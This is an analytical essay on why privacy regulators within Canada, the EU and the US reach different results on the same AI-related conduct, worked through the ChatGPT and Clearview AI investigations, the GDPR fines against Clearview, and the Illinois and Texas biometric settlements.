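# How regulators within one federation reach different results on the same AI case

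## Why one AI case can have several regulators

Federations and unions of states divide the power to regulate companies among several authorities. An AI product usually reaches users in every province or member state at once, so a single complaint about it often comes before many of those authorities. Regulators or courts within one federation or union sometimes reach different findings about the same conduct, order different remedies for it or give it a different legal status, which is called divergence.

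On 6 May 2026, four Canadian privacy offices, one federal and three provincial, published the results of a joint investigation into how the US company OpenAI had built the early models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. All four found that OpenAI had broken the law. The federal office called the matter conditionally resolved because it expects OpenAI's commitments to settle it once the company has carried them out. British Columbia and Alberta called it unresolved, and Quebec reached different conclusions on different issues. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* attributes these different results to differences between the four laws.

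That explanation does not apply where every regulator enforces the same law, so it helps to distinguish three situations. In Canada, several offices can investigate jointly and publish one report, while each applies its own statute to the shared facts. In the European Union, many national authorities apply one law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, many enforcers pursue the same conduct under many laws. A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a state, can sue a company under that state's statutes, alone or with other attorneys general in a multistate action.

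The EU is a union of sovereign states, not a federal state, but it is comparable to one here because it has a single market, a privacy law (the GDPR) that binds companies directly in every member state, and a central board whose rulings bind the national authorities when they disagree. It has no central regulator that enforces the GDPR against ordinary companies, so its enforcement is less centralised than Canada's, although its law is more uniform.

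### Who regulates what

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers personal information that companies handle in the course of business. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own laws, which the federal government has recognised as "substantially similar" and which generally apply in those provinces in place of PIPEDA. British Columbia and Alberta both call theirs the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA-BC and PIPA-AB). According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Provincial laws that may apply instead of PIPEDA*, a substantially similar law must protect privacy as well as PIPEDA does, contain PIPEDA's ten fair information principles, provide independent oversight with a power to investigate, and allow the use of personal information only for appropriate or legitimate purposes.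 These criteria do not require the same wording or penalties as PIPEDA.

PIPEDA still governs information that crosses a provincial or national border, so a company that trains a model on text from the whole internet and sells the result across the country comes under both federal and provincial law. OpenAI argued that the federal and British Columbia offices could not both have jurisdiction, because PIPA-BC excludes information to which the federal act applies. In the full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the British Columbia office rejected this argument. It reasoned that a federal order exempts activity inside the province from PIPEDA, and that Canadian courts let federal and provincial statutes operate side by side under a principle called cooperative federalism.

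The four offices differ most in what they can make a company do. The federal commissioner can summon witnesses and compel evidence, but cannot issue binding orders. If a company ignores a recommendation, the commissioner has to go to the Federal Court. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada spent $771,000 on outside lawyers in 2023–24, a year with five federal court cases, and $138,000 the year after, according to its *Consolidated issue sheets for a general information session (ETHI)* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. In June 2026 the AI company xAI and the social media company X Corp. refused one of the commissioner's recommendations, and he responded by asking for the power to issue orders, according to The Wire Report's *Privacy Commissioner calls for order-issuing powers after X refuses recommendation to comply* (2026).

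All three provincial offices already have that power. In British Columbia, the commissioner can order a company to stop collecting data or to destroy data it collected unlawfully, and a company that disobeys risks a fine of up to $100,000, according to the act's text at BC Publications. In 2021, Quebec's legislature set a much higher maximum for businesses, with administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to DataGuidance's *Quebec* (2021).

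A federal bill would close much of this gap. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), introduced on 15 June, would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA, create a new commission, and provide for binding orders and penalties. It was still before Parliament on 19 September, when Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reported penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. The bill keeps the exemption for provinces with their own privacy laws, so companies would still face four different laws.

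In the EU, each national data protection authority has jurisdiction in its own country, and Article 58 of the GDPR gives them all the same corrective powers, from warnings to fines and bans on processing. In cross-border cases, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, roughly the place where it makes its decisions about personal data. Under a procedure known as the one-stop-shop, the lead authority drafts a decision and the others may object. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles any disputes they cannot resolve.

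The rules are not fully uniform. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) notes that Denmark does not provide for administrative fines. National parliaments have also added rules on matters such as genetic data and the age at which a child can consent to an online service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?* describes these additions as continuing fragmentation.

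The United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has legislated sector by sector, including for banks, health care and video records (Financier Worldwide, *US state privacy landscape complicates global privacy compliance*, 2026). States have passed their own broader laws, and the law blog Byte Back (2026) counted 20 comprehensive state privacy laws at the start of 2026 and 24 by June. Attorneys general enforce the newer ones, and individuals generally cannot sue under them. Most of these laws also give companies time to correct a violation before enforcement begins, typically 30 days and in some states 60, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States*.

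Attorneys general can also use older consumer protection statutes, so even a state without a privacy law has an enforcer. *What increasing privacy enforcement activity means for US privacy legislation*, from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, describes a bipartisan Consortium of Privacy Regulators that nine attorneys general and California's privacy agency have formed to share expertise and investigate together. Each member still decides for itself whether to sue.

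### Five causes of divergence

Suppose a company builds a voice-cloning app from recordings copied from public websites, and the regulators of two provinces, Eastland and Westland, both investigate. Their results could differ in five ways.

The laws may be worded differently. Eastland's statute accepts consent inferred from the circumstances, while Westland's requires written consent, so only Westland finds a violation. British Columbia and Alberta gave this kind of reason in the ChatGPT case. They said in the joint report that their statutes are more specific than PIPEDA, so they "did not have the latitude" to read them as broadly as the federal office read PIPEDA.

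Regulators may also agree about the law but have different powers. Eastland's and Westland's regulators might find the same violation, but Eastland's can order the company to delete the recordings while Westland's can only advise it to. Something similar happened with Clearview AI, a US company that sells facial recognition built on photographs from the internet. Clearview refused the recommendations of a joint Canadian investigation, and in December 2021 the three provincial offices issued binding orders to stop the practice and delete the photographs, as CTV News reported in *Provincial watchdogs order Clearview AI to stop using facial recognition tool* (2021). The federal office had taken part in the same investigation but could not issue such an order.

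Different courts may review the regulators' decisions. If both regulators order deletion, for example, a Westland court might strike down one order while an Eastland court upholds the other. This can happen under the GDPR because a company must challenge an authority in the courts of that authority's own country. How often companies do so varies widely. According to European Commission figures, they challenged all 26 Romanian decisions that found an infringement, but only 23% of those in the Netherlands. Even a challenge that fails can delay an order. In British Columbia, an application for judicial review suspends the commissioner's order until a court decides otherwise, so a company may have to comply with an order in another province while the British Columbia order against the same practice is suspended.

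Regulators can also disagree about competence, meaning which of them is responsible for a case and from what date. For example, if Westland's regulator opens a case in March and the company moves its headquarters to Eastland in April, the two regulators may disagree over who can issue the fine. Timing matters under the GDPR because a company has a lead authority only once it has an establishment in the EU. Until then, each national authority can act alone on its own territory. Afterward, the others can bypass the lead only in exceptional circumstances, with urgent measures that last three months at most. If authorities disagree about where the main establishment is, the EDPB can rule on it.

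The last cause is discretion. With the same law and the same powers, Eastland's regulator fines the company while Westland's accepts a promise to do better. The GDPR allows this by letting an authority impose a fine "in addition to, or instead of" other measures, depending on the circumstances of the case. Discretion also covers whether to open a case. According to the Canadian federal commissioner's briefing, the office, with a budget of $38.4 million, cannot take up every privacy problem and has to choose.

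### Telling the causes apart

One question sorts most cases: would the results still differ if every regulator applied the same text with the same powers?

If the regulators would reach the same result under the same wording and powers, the cause of the difference is wording or powers. Regulators who disagree about whether the company broke the law, or about what would cure the breach, are probably working from different texts. If they agree on both points but only some of them can compel the company, the cause is their powers. If the results would differ even under the same wording and powers, the next step is to check when the difference arose. A difference that appeared only after a judgment suggests that the courts caused it. One that appeared because a regulator stood aside, or because another took over its case, suggests that the cause is competence. If neither happened, the cause is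 discretion.

A law's wording explains less about a regulator's decision when the wording is loose. In the ChatGPT case, the federal office attributed its milder conclusion to a "pragmatic and flexible interpretation of PIPEDA". The text allowed that reading but probably did not require it, and another commissioner might have been stricter under the same words. Wording explains why British Columbia and Alberta could not follow the federal office, but it does not fully explain the federal office's own conclusion.

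The EU comes closest to running the test in practice, because its authorities share one text and, apart from Denmark's fines, much the same powers. According to the European Commission, German authorities adopted 3,261 decisions imposing a corrective measure in 2022, while the Czech authority adopted 8. Germany is a much larger country, so Spain and the Netherlands are a fairer comparison. They received 15,128 and 13,133 complaints that year, but imposed 774 and 17 corrective measures. These totals do not prove that two authorities would treat the same case differently, since they cover different cases and some authorities settle complaints amicably or lack staff. But they make it implausible that a common text alone produces common results. *Second report on the application of the GDPR* (Mildebrath and Faucheux, 2024), a briefing for the European Parliament, also lists divergent national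 interpretations among the problems that persist.

### The case for and against uniformity

The most common complaint is about cost. A national company has to work out what each law requires, and customers have to work out which rights they have. *State of privacy lessons from state laws for national framework*, by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the US patchwork expensive for businesses and confusing for consumers. It urges Congress to pre-empt the state laws and replace them with a single federal one. Canada's federal commissioner makes a softer version of the argument, favouring laws that are interoperable but not identical, so that people have common protections wherever their data goes.

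Divergence can also weaken enforcement. A company can dispute a regulator's jurisdiction before it answers on the substance, and it may choose to comply only with the regulators that can compel it. Coordination takes time too. The European Commission warns that each formal dispute between EU authorities takes up staff time and delays the remedy, and the Canadian commissioner concedes that joint investigations can take longer. The four offices opened their ChatGPT investigation in May 2023 and reported three years later, by which time OpenAI had retired both models they had examined. The federal office took an average of 8.8 months to handle a PIPEDA complaint in 2024–25, but most complaints are far simpler than this one, so having four regulators can explain only part of the delay.

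On the other hand, provinces and states have elected legislatures, and a stricter law in one of them may be what its voters wanted. Waiting for a common standard can also leave people with no standard. Congress has debated a general privacy law for nearly 20 years without passing one, according to Morgan Lewis' *State AGs take the lead on privacy enforcement as federal action* (2025). Without state privacy laws, most of the Americans they cover would have no comprehensive privacy statute.

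Several regulators can also catch a mistake that a single regulator would miss. By November 2023 the EDPB had issued nine binding decisions in disputes over lead authorities' drafts, and each required the lead authority to change its draft. This is decent evidence that objections have an effect, but weaker evidence that they correct errors, because the board decides by majority and can be wrong, and because nine disputes are few compared with the roughly 1,500 drafts that lead authorities had circulated.

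Observers disagree about the size of the problem. Byte Back finds most US state laws converging on a common model, and ITIF, though critical of the patchwork, finds more agreement than disagreement among them. This agreement reduces the harm of leaving the states alone, but it also makes a federal law easier to write. How defensible the differences are also depends on their cause. Local choice is a good defence of differences in wording and powers, since a legislature voted for them, but a poor one when two authorities apply the same article of the same law and the outcome depends on which of them had the file that month.

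## 2020 to 2021: one Canadian report on Clearview AI, three binding orders

Four Canadian privacy offices gathered evidence on Clearview AI together, agreed on what it proved and made the same three recommendations, but only the three provincial offices could make them binding. The case is a fairly clear example of regulators reaching different results because their legal powers differ, although those powers do not explain all the differences among the three orders.

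### How the tool worked

Clearview's system first used a program called a crawler to search public web pages, including Facebook, YouTube and Instagram, and copy any picture in which it detected a face. It also copied the title, the source link and any description. Clearview stored all of this indefinitely, even after the original had disappeared from the web, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021).

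A neural network then turned each face into a vector, a list of 512 numbers representing its features. The Canadian regulators also call this a biometric facial array. Because every stored picture had a vector, software could compare faces by comparing their vectors.

To identify someone, a police officer uploaded a photograph. The system computed the photograph's vector, compared it with all the stored vectors and displayed the matching pictures with links to the pages they came from. Clearview emphasised that it held no names or addresses, but Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2021), pointed out in its decision that the links usually led to pages about the person, such as a social media profile.

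Clearview's database held more than three billion images when the four offices reported. Clearview did not record which country an image came from, but the offices were relatively certain that millions showed people in Canada. Canadian police forces and other organisations had 48 accounts and had run thousands of searches. Most of the accounts were free trials, and only the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, became a paying customer. Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020, during the investigation.

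### One investigation under four laws

Press reports about Clearview appeared in January and February 2020. Each of the four offices then opened its own file under its own statute, but they investigated together. They questioned Clearview, met with it twice in June and sent it one letter in October with their preliminary findings and the orders they were considering. Clearview replied in November, and the offices issued a single report, dated 2 February 2021.

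The four offices worked under a memorandum of understanding that covered only this investigation, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Privacy Guardians Sign Collaboration Agreement* (2022). In spring 2022 they signed a standing agreement, which gives a good idea of the method. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Memorandum of Understanding with Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec* lets them exchange case files, including personal information, to work out who has jurisdiction and to coordinate an investigation. An office that receives confidential material may use it only for the purpose for which it was shared, and needs written consent to pass it on unless the law requires disclosure. Drafts remain the property of the office that wrote them.

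Each office also makes its own decision. The agreement commits the four to a coordinated response only "as permitted by their respective legislation". If they disagree, their staff try to settle the matter, and then the commissioners do. Nobody has a casting vote, and any office can leave the agreement on a month's notice. Canada has no equivalent of the European Data Protection Board, so the offices can make a joint finding only if all of them consent. They have still found the method useful enough to extend. In September 2025, the federal and Ontario commissioners signed an agreement that provides for joint investigations (Carolino, 2025, *Federal, Ontario privacy commissioners revise information-sharing agreement*).

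Only Quebec's commission examined whether Clearview had complied with the province's separate statute on information technology. That statute requires companies to obtain express consent before using biometrics to identify people, and to tell the commission about any biometric database they create. Clearview had done neither. It replied that it had built its database in the United States, but the commission held that the statute applied because Clearview had collected Quebecers' images while doing business in the province.

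### The findings and Clearview's defence

Clearview told all four offices that no Canadian law applied because none of its activities took place in Canada, but it raised this argument only after seeing their preliminary findings. The offices answered that Canadian law can apply to a company without premises in Canada if it has a "real and substantial connection" to the country. Clearview had marketed its tool to Canadian police and copied facial images of people living in Canada.

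Clearview acknowledged that it had never asked anyone for consent. The offices considered facial vectors especially sensitive because people cannot easily change their faces. They also treated creating a vector as a collection and use of personal information separate from copying the photograph. Clearview therefore needed express consent unless an exception applied.

Clearview relied on the exception for "publicly available" information. PIPEDA and the British Columbia and Alberta acts all have this exception, but it covers only sources listed in regulations, such as directories, registries and publications. Clearview argued that "publication" in its ordinary sense includes any public website, and that a narrower reading would restrict freedom of expression. It cited *Lukács*, in which the Federal Court of Appeal had interpreted public availability broadly.

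The offices replied that *Lukács* concerned a different statute, which does not define the term. Canadian courts give privacy laws near-constitutional status, so exceptions should be narrow. The offices also distinguished social media from newspapers and books. A profile changes constantly, and its owner can remove a picture or restrict who sees it. If every public page counted as a publication, people would lose that control as soon as someone copied the page. I think this is the offices' best argument, because it explains why the law would treat a profile differently from a magazine that anyone can read online.

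They also had a fallback argument. Even if a social media page were a publication, the federal exception applies only where the individual provided the information, and Alberta's only where it is reasonable to assume that the individual did. A crawler copies many photographs posted by someone other than the person pictured. British Columbia's exception, as quoted in the law firm Torys' *Saving face(s)* (2025), has no such condition, so the British Columbia office relied more on the main argument.

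Quebec's law exempts information that a law makes public, but it has no broader exception for publicly available information. Clearview argued that a broader exception must be implied, because the statute would otherwise violate freedom of expression. The commission found the text clear and declined to consider the constitutional point because Clearview had not given the province's attorney general the notice that Quebec procedure requires.

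The last shared issue was Clearview's purpose. PIPEDA and the two PIPAs allow companies to handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Quebec's law requires a company to have a serious and legitimate interest in opening a file on someone. Clearview pointed to the murders, robberies and child exploitation cases that its tool had helped police investigate. It compared the harm of a search to that of searching for a person's name on Google, and argued that police were responsible for any mistakes because they decide what to do with a match.

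The offices called the practice mass surveillance by a private company. Clearview was using people's pictures for a purpose unrelated to why they had posted them, and often to their detriment. The vast majority of these people would never be implicated in a crime. Police have broad powers to collect information, within constitutional limits, but a company does not acquire those powers by selling to the police. Clearview could not have cured this breach by getting people's consent.

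The finding about purpose therefore reaches further than the other. It is also easier to contest, because the offices weighed a benefit and a harm they had not measured. They did not assess the tool's accuracy themselves. Clearview had commissioned a test that reported 100% accuracy, which the American Civil Liberties Union had called misleading, and the offices declined to rule on it. They did, however, cite research on facial recognition in general by the US standards institute NIST, which found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black people than for white people.

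The offices reached the same conclusion even though their four laws differed on public information, biometrics and the test for a proper purpose. Agreement was fairly easy because Clearview had asked nobody for consent and had taken everything it could find, so it failed under every version of the rules. The differences would have mattered more if the company had collected less sensitive data or had some basis for claiming implied consent, as they later did in the OpenAI case.

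### The national police and a different statute

In June 2021, the federal office applied the joint findings to the RCMP, a paying customer of Clearview. The RCMP is subject to the Privacy Act, which allows federal institutions to collect personal information only if it relates directly to one of their programmes or activities. The commissioner reasoned in *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2021) that only lawful activities count, so police cannot collect information from a company that gathered it unlawfully. Because Clearview had done so, the commissioner found that the RCMP had also broken the law.

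The RCMP had trouble accounting for its use of the tool. On 29 January 2020 it told the commissioner's office that it had not used Clearview. In February, after the theft of Clearview's client list became public, it admitted that it had. It had bought two licences in October 2019, and its members had opened 17 free trial accounts. In May it reported 78 uses, while Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP said one use could involve several searches for the same person. The office accepted that this was conceivable, but it could link only about 6% of the searches to the identification of child victims and found no explanation for about 85%. An RCMP chief superintendent told members of Parliament that the force had used facial recognition "on only three occasions", according to a transcript at openparliament.ca. He may have been counting only successful cases, since the question was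 about people tried or convicted.

The RCMP disputed the legal finding. It argued that the Privacy Act does not expressly require police to check how a supplier obtained its data, that police lack the expertise to do so, and that it was reasonable to rely on Clearview's assurance that the images were public. The commissioner's request that Parliament amend the act to make the duty clear lends the first argument some support. A House of Commons committee later recommended that the government ensure its suppliers of personal information act lawfully, as reported in Biometric Update's *Canadian lawmakers recommend moratorium regulations for facial recognition use*.

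Despite its objections, the RCMP agreed to carry out all the recommendations, which included training, a system for tracking new ways of collecting data, and privacy assessments before collection begins. The commissioner declared the matter conditionally resolved. He had also made only recommendations to Clearview, without success. A regulator without order-making power can still get cooperation from a public body that expects to keep dealing with it, but a foreign company that has already left the market has much less reason to cooperate.

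### From recommendations to orders

The joint report recommended that Clearview stop offering its service in Canada, stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial arrays of people in Canada, and delete those it held. Before publication, Clearview had said it was prepared to consider staying out of Canada for two more years and would make "best efforts" to limit its collection of Canadian images if the offices suspended the investigation and published nothing. The offices refused. In April 2021 they warned Clearview that the three provincial offices would seek binding orders and that the federal commissioner could apply to the Federal Court. Clearview offered to stay out of the Canadian market for another 18 months, but said it could not carry out the other two recommendations because a photograph does not reveal whether the person in it was in Canada or lives there.

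The provincial offices then found that Clearview had given a US court a different account. In May 2020, in a privacy lawsuit in Illinois, Clearview had said it was blocking searches of photographs geolocated in the state. It also said it would stop making vectors from images whose metadata linked them to Illinois, or that came from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. In September 2021, the British Columbia and Alberta offices asked why it could not do the same for their provinces.

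Clearview replied that these were rough proxies, since metadata may show where someone took a picture but not where the person in it lives. That is true, so no order could have produced a complete deletion. All three offices nonetheless rejected this as a reason to do nothing. British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner concluded in *Order P21-08* that the problem was "not a question of cannot but rather will not". Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner reasoned in *Order P2021-12* (2021) that she could order Clearview to use an imperfect proxy. Quebec's commission thought it incongruous that a company could keep unlawfully obtained data because it had failed to keep track of it.

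The orders followed in December 2021:

| | British Columbia, 14 December | Alberta, 7 December | Quebec, 14 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | Ban on offering clients in the province services that use British Columbians' images and arrays without consent | Stop offering clients in the province any of the services under investigation | No separate clause |
| Collection and use | Best efforts to stop, where people have not consented | Stop, with no mention of consent | Stop compiling files on people, collecting images without consent and making vectors from them, in the course of business in Quebec |
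| Deletion | Best efforts to delete images and arrays collected without consent | Delete all images and arrays collected from people in Alberta | Destroy images and vectors obtained or made without consent in the course of business in Quebec |
| Standard of effort | "Best efforts" | "Similar good faith steps" to those in Illinois | No qualification |
| Deadline | 25 January 2022 | No date for compliance | 90 days from receipt for destruction, no date for the rest |
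| Proof | Written evidence by the same deadline | Report within 50 days on the steps taken | None required |

The clauses on services would probably differ less in practice than in wording. Quebec's order does not mention clients, but the commission treats a photograph uploaded by a Quebec user as one that Clearview collects in Quebec, so a search from the province would probably breach the ban on collecting images without consent. British Columbia's clause, read literally, might allow a version of the tool that contained no images of British Columbians, or only images of those who had agreed, but Alberta's would not.

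The orders also differ on consent. The offices had jointly found that consent could not make Clearview's purpose appropriate, yet British Columbia and Quebec limited most of their clauses to images collected without consent. Alberta's wording fits the joint finding better. The difference has no practical effect for now, because Clearview has not asked anyone for consent.

The most important difference between the orders is the standard of effort they set. British Columbia's commissioner required Clearview to make best efforts and expected, at a minimum, the safeguards it had adopted for Illinois. Alberta's commissioner also used Illinois as the benchmark, and reserved the right to issue further orders. Quebec's commission required Clearview to achieve a result, so the company could satisfy Alberta by filtering on metadata and still breach Quebec's order if Quebecers' faces remained in the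 database. Scassa's *Clearview AI and Compliance with Canadian Privacy Laws* summarises all three orders as requiring best efforts to stop collection, but only British Columbia's uses those words.

Discretion explains most of these differences. All three offices could issue binding orders, and I see nothing in the findings that obliged British Columbia to write "best efforts" or Quebec to leave it out. Quebec's statute does explain some of its order's wording, such as the ban on compiling files. Clearview also had different ways to challenge the orders. It could appeal Quebec's order to the Court of Québec, according to the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec's *La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques* (2021). British Columbia's order was subject only to judicial review, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Commissioner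 orders Clearview AI to stop collecting, delete images of British Columbians* (2021). Clearview went to court in all three provinces.

### What the joint investigation could not provide

The shared report saved the provincial offices much work. British Columbia and Alberta issued orders of a few pages that relied on its findings, and British Columbia attached the whole report. Quebec's commission used the same evidence but gave Clearview a new notice in September and wrote a 22-page decision under its own law. Clearview had no chance to persuade one office of an argument that another had rejected.

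But no office could issue an order for the whole country. The federal commissioner could have asked the Federal Court for one but chose not to. Scassa points out that the court would have heard the case afresh, without deferring to his findings, and wonders whether he was unwilling to risk losing. A loss would have cast doubt on conclusions that all four offices shared. His decision may have protected the provincial orders, but it left people outside Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, more than half of Canadians, without a regulator's order requiring Clearview to delete their facial data.

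Clearview's withdrawal in 2020 covered the whole country, so the gap affects the data and any return to the market. Separate orders may also be harder to carry out than a national one, because Clearview would have to sort faces by province, and an image's metadata or web address presumably identifies the country more often than the province. The database kept growing after the withdrawal. Quebec's commission noted in its decision that Clearview was advertising more than 10 billion images by November 2021, over three times the number in the joint report, and Scassa puts the later figure at more than 50 billion.

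## 2020 to 2025: facial recognition before European authorities and US states

Clearview's copying of photographs also came before data protection authorities in Europe and courts in the United States. Its conduct was much the same as in Canada, but the laws, enforcers and dates differed, so the comparison is imperfect. Six European authorities applied the GDPR and all six objected to Clearview's conduct, but only four fined it. In the United States, a private lawsuit in Illinois led to nationwide restrictions on Clearview's business, while a Vermont court dismissed the state's suit without deciding whether Clearview had broken the law.

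### Six European authorities apply one law

The earliest of the six cases began with one man's complaint. In January 2021, Hamburg's authority told Clearview to delete the mathematical template it had made of his face, but not the photographs, and took no action for anyone else. That May, an alliance of privacy groups, including the Austrian organisation noyb, filed complaints in five countries, according to noyb's *€ 20 Mio Fine for Clearview AI in Italy* (2022).

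Italy's authority imposed the first fine on Clearview, of €20 million. The European Data Protection Board's *Facial recognition* reports that the authority also ordered the company to stop processing data about people in Italy, delete what it held on them and appoint a representative in the EU. Greece's authority fined Clearview the same amount five months later.

The French authority, the CNIL, first sent Clearview a formal notice in November 2021 and got no reply, so it added a failure to cooperate to its findings, according to the CNIL's *Facial recognition 20 million euros penalty against CLEARVIEW AI* (2022). It gave Clearview two months to delete its data on people in France and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Clearview sent no evidence that it had complied, and in 2023 the CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million (Privacy Laws & Business, *France's DPA fines Clearview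 AI €5.2 million*), the equivalent of 52 days of delay.

| Authority | Decision | GDPR breaches found | Fine | Order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | Biometric data processed without consent | None | Delete one complainant's template | Nothing to pay |
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | Articles 5, 6, 9, 12 to 15 and 27 | €20 million | Stop, delete data on people in Italy, appoint a representative | No public record by October 2022 |
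| Greece | 13 July 2022 | Articles 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 15 and 27 | €20 million | Stop, delete data on people in Greece | No public record by October 2022 |
| France | 17 October 2022 | Articles 6, 12, 15, 17 and 31 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop processing without a legal basis, delete within two months | Unpaid in 2023 |
| Austria | May 2023 | Articles 5, 6, 9 and 27 | None | Delete one complainant's data, appoint a representative | Nothing to pay |
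| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | Articles 6, 9, 12, 14, 15 and 27 | €30.5 million | End the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The authorities largely agreed about the law. Article 6 requires a legal basis for using personal data, Article 9 restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, and Articles 12 to 15 give people rights to information and access. Clearview had not asked people for consent or told them what it was doing, so it had little defence on any of these points.

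### Why no authority took the lead

Clearview had no lead authority because it had no establishment in the EU, so each authority acted for its own territory. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* therefore labels the Dutch decision a "national case".

The GDPR can still apply to a company with no EU office if the company monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, and the authorities held that Clearview did. Article 27 then requires the company to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative is a point of contact and does not count as an establishment, so obeying the Italian and Austrian orders to appoint a representative would not have given Clearview a lead authority.

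Under this arrangement, European authorities coordinated less than Canada's regulators had in their joint investigation, and they issued separate decisions over more than three years. An Italian order also did not protect people in a country whose authority had opened no case. With a lead authority, one decision could have covered the whole union.

### Why some authorities fined Clearview and others did not

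Several authorities issued decisions because there was no lead authority. All six had the same legal text and the same power to fine, and no court had intervened, so the different results must have come from the authorities' discretion, mainly over how much of Clearview's conduct to examine. Hamburg and Austria each resolved one person's complaint and gave that person a remedy. The other four dealt with everyone in their countries whose face might be in the database, which made a large fine and a general deletion order easier to justify.

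Procedure partly explains the Austrian result. Austria's authority decides complaints and imposes fines in separate proceedings, so the absence of a fine in its ruling on the complaint does not necessarily mean that it thought Clearview deserved none. But it could have opened proceedings to impose a fine, and the GDPR did not require Hamburg to protect only the man who had complained.

The authorities that fined Clearview also chose different amounts. The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The French authority treated €20 million as the most it could impose, but two years later the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million. Clearview is too small for 4% of its turnover to be the likely explanation. The Dutch authority probably treated some of the breaches as separate conduct, since the cap applies to the total only when the breaches concern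 the same or linked operations.

The four original fines totaled €90.5 million, according to The Next Web's *The Dutch are having none of Clearview AI harvesting your photos* (2024), or €95.7 million with the French penalty. Clearview seems to have largely ignored them. According to ETCentric's *France Sanctions Clearview AI €20M for Violating GDPR Rules*, there was no public record by October 2022 that Clearview had paid Italy or Greece, and the authorities have few legal means of collecting money abroad. In 2023, a CNIL spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that Clearview had paid none of its French penalties.

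Clearview filed no objection to the Dutch fine and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Its chief legal officer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, as reported in Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. In response, the Dutch authority considered whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

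The differences between the six decisions therefore mattered less in practice than they appear to in the table. Clearview had no office in the EU and little reason to cooperate, so the authorities had little actual power over it, even though the statute gave them equal powers. This reduced the practical difference between an order to delete one man's template and the much stronger combination of a €20 million fine and an order covering a whole country.

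### Illinois and the 2022 settlement

In the United States, private plaintiffs achieved more than the European regulators had. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 bars private companies from obtaining people's biometric information without written consent, profiting from it, or disclosing it except in a few listed situations.

Individuals can enforce the act themselves. As the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois summarized in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, they can seek an injunction and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if greater. If Clearview held the faces of a million Illinois residents, negligent violations alone could cost it $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value in January 2024.

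Illinois limited this exposure in August 2024 with an amendment that allows each person at most one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that the limit also applies to cases that were already pending.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, sued Clearview under the Illinois act in May 2020 and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the country, unless it complies with the Illinois act. For five years, Clearview also may not serve state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police. Illinois residents can ask Clearview to block their faces from search results, but they must upload a photograph to do so.

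These terms are milder than the European orders. Clearview kept its business with government agencies elsewhere, and residents who do nothing may stay in the database. But because of the terms, Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. Clearview is based in New York, so it could hardly ignore an American court as it had ignored the CNIL, and it faced damages it could not afford. Either fact could explain why it settled, and it is unclear from the case which mattered more.

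### Facebook's face-tagging feature in Illinois and Texas

The case of Facebook's face-tagging feature shows more clearly how much depends on who may sue. The feature compared the faces in users' photographs with stored templates and suggested whom to name. Illinois and Texas both require companies to get consent before capturing biometric identifiers, but Illinois lets the people affected sue, while in Texas only the attorney general can.

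Illinois users brought a class action, a lawsuit in which a few people represent everyone with the same complaint, and Facebook settled it for $650 million. A federal court in California approved the settlement in February 2021. Texas's attorney general sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in February 2022. In July 2024 he announced that it would pay $1.4 billion over five years.

| | Illinois | Texas |
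|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | People whose biometric data Facebook had taken | The attorney general |
| Sum available per violation | $1,000 or $5,000 | Up to $25,000 |
| Settlement | $650 million | $1.4 billion over five years |
| Who received the money | About 1.6 million claimants, at least $345 each, and their lawyers | The state |
| Settlement per resident, 2020 census | About $51 | About $48 |

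The Texas settlement is more than twice as large as the Illinois one, but Texas also has more than twice as many people. The two settlements are almost equal per resident, and the Texas money is worth slightly less because Meta pays it in instalments. The totals therefore don't show that an attorney general recovers more than private lawyers do.

The recipients differ much more than the amounts. In Illinois, the lawyers received $97.5 million, which left about $552 million for the roughly 1.6 million people who had filed claims. Most of the roughly 6.9 million class members received nothing because they did not file claims. In Texas, the state received the settlement and residents got no individual payments, though they may benefit from how the state uses it.

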